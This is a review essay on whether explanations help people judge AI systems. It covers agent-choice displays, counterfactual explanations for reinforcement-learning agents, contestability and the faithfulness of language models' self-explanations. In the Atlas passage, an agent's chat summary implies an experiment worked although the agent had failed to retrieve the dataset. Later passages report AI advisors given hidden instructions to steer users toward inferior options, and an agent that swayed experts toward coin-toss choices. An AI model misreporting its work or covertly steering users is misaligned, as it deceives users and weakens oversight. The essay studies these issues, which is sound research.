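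The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the researchers chose an extreme result for the single analysis, and people who saw only that result could not know where the median lay. Neither question had a single right answer, so the study could show that people relied less on one result, but not that they became better at telling a good analysis from a bad one. Experts had written all the alternatives. If an agent wrote its own, some might be poor, and moving towards the median would then be a mistake.

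People who are given a choice can also pick the answer they want to hear. One participant settled on the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and two worried that the display would encourage researchers to run many analyses and report the one they liked.

### Catching choices during and after a run

An agent building a website makes many more choices than an analyst testing one idea, and users may find it easier to deal with those choices while the agent works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a prototype from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Sidecar is a panel beside the agent's chat where a second language model follows the work, lists decisions that the user's instructions left open, and suggests directions the user might want to explore. The panel can't change the work, so users can try out ideas without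 the agent acting on them.

Sixteen people at a technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made web tools and half made short videos. With Sidecar, the median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of was 6 out of 7, up from 4, but the rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building, realised that they wanted something else and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished interface.

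Users could not judge every decision. A designer with no coding background was shown gaps in an algorithm, which she had been happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font.

When an agent works for hours, users have to review its choices afterwards. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Atlas, a workspace that presents a research agent's work as a tree, with the user's goal at the root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its recorded reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments.

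The same abandoned directions were in the ordinary chat log, but participants often missed them there. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Eight participants treated the unused branches as a list of things to try next. During a further week of use, one participant learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset, although the agent had suggested in its chat summary that the experiment worked.

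Atlas reduced the reported workload from a median of 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale, whereas Sidecar and the path maps increased mental effort. A display of alternatives probably saves effort for people who would otherwise search for them and adds work for everyone else. Without Atlas, people had to search a long log for the agent's decisions, while without Sidecar they could simply wait.

Neither study tested whether people's judgements were correct. Atlas can show only the options that the agent recorded. One researcher Suh and colleagues interviewed had found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Atlas would not show that limit as a branch if the agent never treated it as a choice. Sidecar is more likely to catch such limits because it looks for anything the user didn't specify, but it relies on a second model to detect them.

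### Whether users can judge what they see

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, show how hard that judgement can be. They gave 20 professionals half an hour and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so someone had to invent a stand-in. Left to itself, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same facts it then used to predict it. The model scored around 90% or more, but the score did not measure how well it could predict who would leave.

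Of the 15 people who got as far as a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of the 11 were experts in data science. Experts understood more of what the agent had built, scoring 51% on average against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts, who had left nearly everything to the agent, scored zero.

People who stayed closely involved understood more but finished less. Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero for understanding. Another kept reading the agent's output, although she said she didn't understand it and couldn't "really pick out issues".

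Ma and colleagues did not test a display of alternatives, and their sample was small. Such a display might have helped, for instance by showing how the score changed with a different stand-in. But a novice might have picked the version with the highest score, which could well be the flawed one. To use the comparison properly, a novice would need to know why a very high score can be a sign of a flaw.

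### Asking before acting

An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking the user before it chooses. The teacher could have said at once whether the children lived in the state. Ma and colleagues recommend smaller steps and compulsory check-ins, and one of Atlas's users wanted checkpoints before important decisions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues object that a complex task involves too many choices to ask about, and that people may not know what they prefer until they have seen the options. There is some evidence that interruptions burden users. In Sidecar's trial, six people complained about having to stop other work when an agent stalled or needed their input. Daily users of agents also told Pu and colleagues that they would resent prominent suggestions while they waited, although people are more likely to resent a suggestion than a question the agent needs answered.

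However, the number of choices can favour asking. Ten independent yes-or-no choices require ten questions but produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. No agent will run all of these paths, and no user would read them all, so a display has to leave most of them out. Running even a few takes time and computing power, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure.

Asking works best when the user already knows the answer, as the teacher did. Asking the designers how to construct a stand-in for employees leaving would have been less useful. The wording of the question matters too. One researcher interviewed for Atlas said they took an agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out its options with reasons. That may have been sensible, but in another trial experts followed an agent's preference even though it was random.

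None of these studies compared asking first with showing the alternatives afterwards. An agent can combine the two when it can explore without committing itself. The aquarium agent could have looked up several prices, found that residency changed the total, and asked about residency before buying anything. When an action is hard to undo, the agent has to tell the user about the choice beforehand. For example, telling a user in a hurry about a shorter route doesn't help once the delivery robot has taken the detour.

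## The sceptical view that an accurate explanation can support a wrong verdict

The proposals so far differ over what to show the user, but they all assume that a true account of a system's choice helps people judge that choice. Sceptics doubt this because a counterfactual describes how a system behaves, and someone can know that exactly without knowing whether the behaviour is good. Wachter and colleagues' example of trusting someone because of their star sign illustrates the same point.

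### Two robots with the same explanation

Suppose the building has a second delivery robot, identical to the first except for one extra reward. Its trainers gave it 5 points for passing a charging bay, to teach it where the bay was, and forgot to remove the reward after training. The bay is on the detour, so the detour is worth 11 points to this robot instead of 6. The corridor is worth the same to both robots.

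| Chance of slipping | Corridor | Detour, first robot | Detour, second robot | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | Both take the detour |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 11 | Only the second takes the detour |
| 0 (dry floor) | 12 | 6 | 11 | Both take the corridor |

Both robots would have taken the corridor if the floor had been dry, so a user who hears this can't tell which robot they have. The difference matters at 0.1, where the second robot still goes past the bay. The user then loses 3 points a trip, because the bay is worth nothing to them.

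The explanation doesn't even distinguish one robot's good choices from its bad ones. If the user asks the second robot about its detour on a day when the chance of slipping is 0.3, and again when it is 0.1, the dry-floor answer is true both times, but the detour is justified only on the first day.

Showing where each route leads may not help either. If the display translates points into steps and slips, the two robots look identical, since both offer a choice between 14 safe steps and 8 risky ones. The 5 points don't correspond to anything that happens to the user or the parcel.

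Some further questions do separate the robots. The first robot switches to the corridor when the chance of slipping falls below 0.2. For the second, the switching point is where

$$12 - 30p = 11, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{30}$$

A user who learned that a robot walks six extra steps to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of slipping would have good reason to be suspicious. They still wouldn't know what was wrong, because a robot that ignored the bay but lost 180 points for every slip would also switch at 1/30.

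The obvious test of the bay's influence, asking what the robot would do if the bay were gone, can mislead. With a 0.3 chance of slipping, the second robot would still take the detour, by 6 points to 3, and this true answer would reassure a user who ought to be worried. It works better to ask what the robot would do if the bay were in the corridor. The second robot would then value the corridor at 8 and the detour at 6, so it would change its route, while the other two robots would keep theirs. One question can therefore be enough, but only for a user who already suspects the bay and thinks of moving it.

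Developers of language models have a similar problem. When a model acts against its operator's wishes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to know whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and pursued its own goal anyway. Its researchers examine what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning, although they treat the written reasoning cautiously. A user with one action and one counterfactual has much less evidence.

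### An absurd explanation of a correct decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that an absurd-sounding explanation doesn't necessarily mean the decision was wrong. They study what evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision, such as refusing a loan or accusing a student of cheating.

Let *p(x)* be the true chance that an applicant with features *x* will repay a loan, and *p̂(x)* the model's estimate. The bank is willing to lend when the chance is above a threshold τ. The decision that the applicant's features warrant, *d*, and the decision the bank actually makes, *d̂*, are then

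$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refused applicant has a strong case if they should have got the loan, but a counterfactual explanation doesn't establish this. It describes a very similar applicant who would have got the loan. If the two applicants are so alike that they should get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake may have been to approve the other applicant.

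Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment. Its model gives an applicant 89%, so the bank refuses the loan. The model would have given 91% if the applicant had earned £100 more a year. If the true chance is 88% at either income, the refusal was correct and approval at the higher income would have been the mistake, even though £100 a year is a silly reason to refuse someone.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the system gets this case or a very similar one wrong. That is weak evidence, because most models make errors somewhere. It also depends on the user's intuition being right. Two applicants may differ only in age, one 17 and the other 18, but the bank has a good reason to lend only to the one who is legally an adult.

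They prove similar results for two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, which shows whether each feature raises or lowers the model's estimate. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the applicant can infer only that some of the model's estimates for similar cases are off. The decisions may still all be right. Anchors finds a set of conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. If those conditions conflict with a sound human reason, the applicant can infer at most that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

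In their view, three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The bank may have had a fact about the applicant wrong, and correcting it would change the result. The model may have lacked relevant evidence, such as early drafts of an essay that a student is accused of not writing. Equally good models may also disagree, because developers make many arbitrary choices in training and different choices could have produced a different model. If 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve, at least 40 are wrong whichever answer is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 0.4 chance of being wrong about this person.

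For the delivery robot, the first kind of evidence would expose a wrong estimate of the chance of slipping. None of the three kinds would necessarily expose the charging bay's role. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision-maker's aims, and the second robot's facts are correct. Retraining it with the same rewards would only produce more robots that go past the bay.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already objected to relying on explanations produced after the decision. They argue that in most situations where people ask for such an explanation, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, so the provider might manipulate it. A provider could do this with counterfactuals without saying anything false. For example, the second robot's manufacturer could mention the dry floor and leave out the bay.

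### Mistaking the system's reasons for causes

A true statement about a system can also give people a false belief about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors related to salary. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

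Everyone rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether people with it tend to earn more and, separately, on whether Tom should acquire it in the hope of earning more. The correct answers can differ, since people who rent penthouses probably earn a lot, but renting one won't get Tom a raise.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than the other two groups. But they were no more likely than people who saw only the prediction to think the factors were associated with high salaries. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes higher salaries, which the AI had no information about. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for having an advanced degree or working in a particular sector, two factors people already thought worth changing.

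A second experiment with 271 people found the effect again and tested a correction. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered the ratings for recommended changes to about the same level as the ratings from people who saw only the prediction.

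This remedy is simple, but participants saw the reminder before answering about each factor, which is more often than most software would show it. The researchers also made up the explanations, and nobody had to act on the advice in them. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in less familiar domains, which would be a particular problem for non-experts, but they have not yet tested that prediction.

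With an agent, the same confusion could make things worse. Suppose the delivery robot recognises a slippery floor by its yellow warning sign, and would have taken the corridor if the sign had not been there. Singh and colleagues suggested that users might change a robot's surroundings once they know what affects its behaviour. A user who did this would remove the sign. The robot would then take the corridor, where the floor was still wet, and slip on three trips in ten, although it never slipped on the detour. A counterfactual outcome is less open to this misreading because it is a claim about what would happen in the world.

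An accurate counterfactual can also make a good system look bad. *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) gives two small examples with "suppressor variables", which are inputs that reveal nothing about the outcome by themselves but help the model correct another input. Suppose the robot's floor sensor gives higher readings on wet floors and in warm weather, and the robot uses a thermometer to correct for the warmth. At a given sensor reading, a higher temperature means less of the reading comes from water. So the robot would have taken the corridor if the thermometer had shown five more degrees with the same sensor reading. A user who knows that warm air doesn't prevent slipping might decide that the robot had made a mistake, although it was using the thermometer correctly. The paper concludes that popular counterfactual methods, and methods that score the importance of each input, cannot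 systematically answer the questions people ask when they check a system's quality.

### Good arguments for an option chosen at random

Explanations can also persuade. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a trial that tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe the trial in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Its participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each used the coding agent Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end an advisory programme for its farms.

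The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measuring productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms with a levels adjustment or by difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time
- assessing all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
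- counting each farm equally or in proportion to its production

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin toss that participants didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

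Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

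Both options were reasonable each time, so these people were not making mistakes. Nor were they wrong to use the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference there moved people by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the coin tosses for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That comparison was exploratory, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

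The agent gave ordinary arguments rather than counterfactual explanations, but the result matters for both. If the coin had landed the other way, many of the same experts would probably have given equally good reasons for the opposite choice. So a manager who asks someone why they accepted an agent's strategy can't treat a fluent answer as proof that the person judged the strategy independently.

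Another experiment used decisions that each had one best option and three inferior ones. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisors about decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisors helpful. Because the advisors were trying to mislead, this is a harsher test than an honest explanation of a bad strategy, but it shows that users may not notice when a system serves a goal they don't share, even on everyday questions.

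### When explanations help people catch errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students. The explanations in these studies were not counterfactual either. In the first study, 27 students looked for the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a language model's written reasoning or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the AI.

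| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. The second study gave 100 students similar puzzles, chosen so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten. Students who read written explanations replaced the AI's wrong answers with right ones 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each answer. These results are only tentative support for the sceptics, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), each group had only 20 people, and these two groups got their advice from different AI models.

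In the third study, by contrast, explanations helped. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, and the AI was again wrong on four out of ten. Students who saw a language model's explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also accepted more of its correct answers and got 72.5% of the questions right, while no other group did better than the AI's 60%.

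Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, although the models and the quality of the explanations also differed. Another reason may be that readers can check a written argument against a written question line by line. If so, explanations should help most when users can test them, and a beginner looking at a strange shogi move would benefit less. Even in the LSAT study, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

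Better scores don't always mean better judgement. If an AI is right three times out of four, a person who always follows it will score 75% without judging its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", which means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. It rose from 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. But the richer displays only changed how often people followed the AI, and people got no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

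### How defenders can reply

Defenders can agree that one counterfactual is not proof and recommend asking for several. The charging bay example supports them, since asking the right question exposes the second robot at once. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have "what-if" access, so that they can try inputs they choose themselves. A range can be more informative than a single case. In the house-price experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, counterfactuals that gave an interval significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. An interval would show that the second robot takes the detour whenever the chance of slipping is above 1/30, but the user would still have to find out why.

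Splitting the reward by source would answer that, because one bar would show 5 points for passing the charging bay. This is the most direct reply to the example, but it works only if the designers listed the bay as a separate source before training, and designers who had forgotten the bonus might not have done so. A bar labelled "other" would at least show the user 5 points that needed explaining.

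Defenders can also point to displays of alternatives, such as Agentic Path Maps, which don't rely on the user to think of the right question. According to 凤凰网, the Anthropic researchers similarly recommend that an agent give the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants in their trial often abandoned a side they had already taken. Giving both cases should make it harder for a coin toss to settle the matter, but it wouldn't reveal the charging bay if both were about steps and slips.

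A more modest defence is that users can't check every choice an agent makes, so an explanation that directed their attention to the doubtful ones would be useful even if it proved nothing. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for challenging a decision. But this only works if the explanation seems odder when something is wrong, and the dry-floor explanation sounds equally sensible for both robots.

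## Whether the counterfactuals are true of the system

The dry-floor explanation was at least true of both delivery robots. Automatic methods often produce counterfactuals that are false, and they can be false in different ways. An explanation of the first robot's detour could contain any of these errors:

- The robot would not act as claimed. Suppose the explanation is that it would have taken the corridor if the chance of slipping had been 0.25. The corridor would then be worth 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 points, still less than the detour's 6, so the robot would not have changed its route.
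- The altered situation could not occur. A generated picture might show the parcel at its destination while the robot is still carrying it.
- The predicted outcome is wrong. The explanation might put the corridor at 3 points when the real chance of slipping is 0.05 and the corridor is worth 10.5.

### Whether the agent would act as claimed

Validity is easy to measure for a game agent. Researchers give it each altered picture and count how often it takes the intended action. Huber and colleagues did this for GANterfactual-RL and for Olson's method, and also measured how much each picture had changed:

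$$\text{proximity} = 1-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert_1}{255\,S}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert_0}{S}$$

Here *s* is the original picture, *s′* is the counterfactual, and *S* is the number of colour values in a picture, each between 0 and 255. Proximity falls as the total size of the changes grows, and sparsity falls as more values change. An unaltered picture scores 1 on both.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson's method |
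|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, hunts blue ghosts | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pacman, collects power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pacman, avoids ghosts | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The agents had five actions in Pacman and six in Space Invaders, so random actions would match the intended one about 20% of the time in Pacman and 17% in Space Invaders. Olson's method did little better than chance. GANterfactual-RL did much better, but between 30% and 54% of its pictures were still false.

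A user who sees a single counterfactual for the ghost-avoiding agent is therefore more likely than not to be looking at a false one, and can't tell this from the picture. Seeing more counterfactuals doesn't solve the problem. Participants in Huber and colleagues' trial saw five per agent, each for a different situation. If the average validity held for those situations, the chance that all five were true for the blue-ghost agent was 0.59⁵, or about 7%.

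Software could test each picture on the agent and discard the failures before anyone saw them. GANterfactual-RL makes a picture in about a hundredth of a second, so this would take little time, but many users would get no answer to their question.

The methods barely differ in proximity, with every average between 0.992 and 0.998. For the blue-ghost agent, Olson's method changed two thirds of the colour values, but by an average of only about 2 out of 255 across the whole picture. Most people wouldn't notice these changes, but the agent's network receives all of them. A user might therefore attribute the new action to a ghost that has visibly moved, when the faint changes were partly responsible.

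Huber and colleagues tested each picture by copying it four times, which removed all motion and makes validity harder to interpret. An agent that runs from an approaching ghost might ignore one that stands still. Its action could then change even if the generator had altered nothing, and a good counterfactual could fail because the movement was missing. Copying the unaltered frame four times and counting how often the action changed would measure this effect.

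Validity also depends on the recordings used to train the generator. For the blue-ghost agent, Huber and colleagues trained a second generator on recordings they had not cleaned. Validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50. A trained agent tends to repeat a few routes, so raw recordings contain many copies of the same states and few examples of rare actions. This gives the generator little from which to learn what would lead to a rare action, which may be what a puzzled user asks about. Cleaning can't add situations that the agent seldom meets. It left only about 41,000 states for the ghost-avoiding agent, compared with more than 230,000 for each of the other two Pacman agents, which may be why validity was lowest for that agent.

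### Whether the altered state could occur

RACCER searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state, so it avoids invalid and impossible states by construction. Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with GANterfactual-RL in the dragon-shooting game and in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid and may fail to move on ice. The last three measures in the table run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

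| Measure | Dragon game, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Reachability | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity (unlikelihood of the path) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

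RACCER gets perfect validity because it discards every state in which the agent doesn't take the desired action. The share of queries that got a valid answer is a fairer comparison. In the dragon game, this was 75% for RACCER and 58% for GANterfactual-RL, and in Frozen Lake it was 81% and 46%. RACCER still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the validity scores.

RACCER's reachability scores correspond to paths of about three steps, given the limit of 20 actions. GANterfactual-RL's scores near 1 are harder to interpret. Gajcin and Dusparic looked for each of its states in a tree of possible futures and gave the worst score to any state they didn't find. They found almost none, even in Frozen Lake, where all of the states counted as realistic. The realism check there required only an agent and a goal, so an image with the goal in a new place would pass, although the agent can't move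 the goal. But a state can also be missing from the tree because it could only have followed from a different past, which may be what the user was asking about.

RACCER's own paths are often unlikely. The fidelity formula converts the agent's values into probabilities, and a score of 0.79 means the agent would follow the path with an average probability of 0.21. But an agent that always takes the highest-valued action either follows a path or doesn't. The uncertainty scores are easier to trust because they come from playing each sequence ten times. The agent ended up taking the desired action in 82% of runs in the dragon game and 92% in Frozen Lake.

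Explanations got worse for agents that Gajcin and Dusparic had trained for only a tenth of the usual time. In Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and RACCER answered 44% of queries instead of 81%. In the dragon game, the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that were realistic fell from 76% to 47%. An undertrained agent acts partly at random, so a generator has trouble learning what distinguishes situations where it goes left from those where it goes right. This is a problem because badly trained agents are the ones whose odd behaviour most needs explaining.

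The 2026 bike-sharing tests leave more questions unanswered. GANterfactual-RL's score of 82% for realistic states may be too high, because the three rules that Gajcin and colleagues checked only compare each station's figures with its capacity. A state could satisfy all three and still contain more bikes than the whole scheme owns. The evaluation gives no figures for validity or reachability, so it doesn't show how often the agent would act as claimed in the states GANterfactual-RL generated. The 100 test states were also those where the agent's best and worst actions differed most, so the results might not hold for more ordinary decisions.

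### Whether the predicted outcome is right

An explanation that compares outcomes can report the agent's estimates accurately and still be wrong about the world. If a spectator had asked why AlphaGo preferred its mistaken move 79 to another move, the estimates in the explanation would have come from the same value network that had missed the danger. The bars in reward decomposition have the same weakness.

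Even random errors make the chosen option look better than it is. Suppose two routes are both worth 6 points, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 too low. The agent takes the route with the higher estimate.

| Estimates | Chosen route | Rejected route |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

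On average, the explanation would show a 2-point advantage that doesn't exist. More alternatives would make the problem worse, because the agent would have more chances to pick an overestimate.

An independent simulator can expose such errors by running both options and comparing the results. If the real chance of slipping is 0.05, the average over 100 simulated trips through the corridor would usually fall within about 1.3 points of 10.5, well above the detour's 6. But the simulator's slip rate has to come from a count of real slips, since a simulator that used the robot's own figure of 0.3 would reproduce the mistake.

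Running both options is also possible for some language-model agents. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores an agent to a decision point in a question-answering task, carries out two different choices, and measures the difference in results. Where this is impractical, the method uses a predictor with a randomised correction. The method is meant for training agents, but the same comparison could check an explanation of why one search was better than another.

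### Explanations that language models write

Unlike a Pacman agent, a language model can write a fluent explanation of any answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed testing whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that penguins can't fly, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers.

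GPT-4 once answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues' main measure, precision, is the share of altered questions on which the reader predicts correctly:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o_{x'}\bigr]$$

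*C\** is the set of altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer, *h(x′)* is the reader's prediction and *o* is the model's actual answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when these questions are more varied. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision fell to 38% when the researchers made the models justify an answer they had not chosen, so it can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how sensible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), so they could not detect bad explanations by plausibility.

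Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since readers might have guessed the answers anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore uses two rounds of predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

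The effect depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points when they added background facts, but fell by 2 when GPT-3.5 wrote the altered question. Some explanations were persuasive without being informative. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

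Language models that read the explanations gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the model judge matched the human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a model may not help a person much.

This limits what can be concluded from a larger and more favourable study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two cases in a pair differed in no more than two features. Five language models, and no people, predicted the answers. The study measures the fraction of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

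$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did contain information about how they decide. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 once chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

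### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A user can also ask a language model directly what would have changed its answer. An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the accuracy of such counterfactuals varied a good deal with the model and the task. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on small sets of invented cases covering every combination of two to four features. This let them record a model's answer to every case and find the smallest change that would actually have altered its decision.

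Each model classified a case, then rewrote the case to change its own answer. The researchers gave it the rewritten case in a new conversation, where its earlier answer could not influence it. When the task was to predict income from age and education, 97% of the rewritten cases changed the answer, but the edits were much larger than necessary. On house prices, o3 was asked what would have made it predict more than 1.5 million dollars. In 46% of cases it described the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. This is like saying that the delivery robot would have taken the corridor if nobody could ever slip there, which is true but doesn't reveal that the robot would switch at 0.2.

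When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The models now changed too little, as if the robot had given 0.25 as its threshold. Across all tasks, the models found the true minimum only 15% of the time. Randomness doesn't explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's income task in 50 ways, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. In a sample of another model's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer and reasoned about the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system.

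Training can improve this kind of self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected answers, edits the prompt and samples new answers to identify what made the difference. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Two other models trained on such results became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their answers, even for kinds of prompt they had not trained on. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers, but they misled strong readers with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

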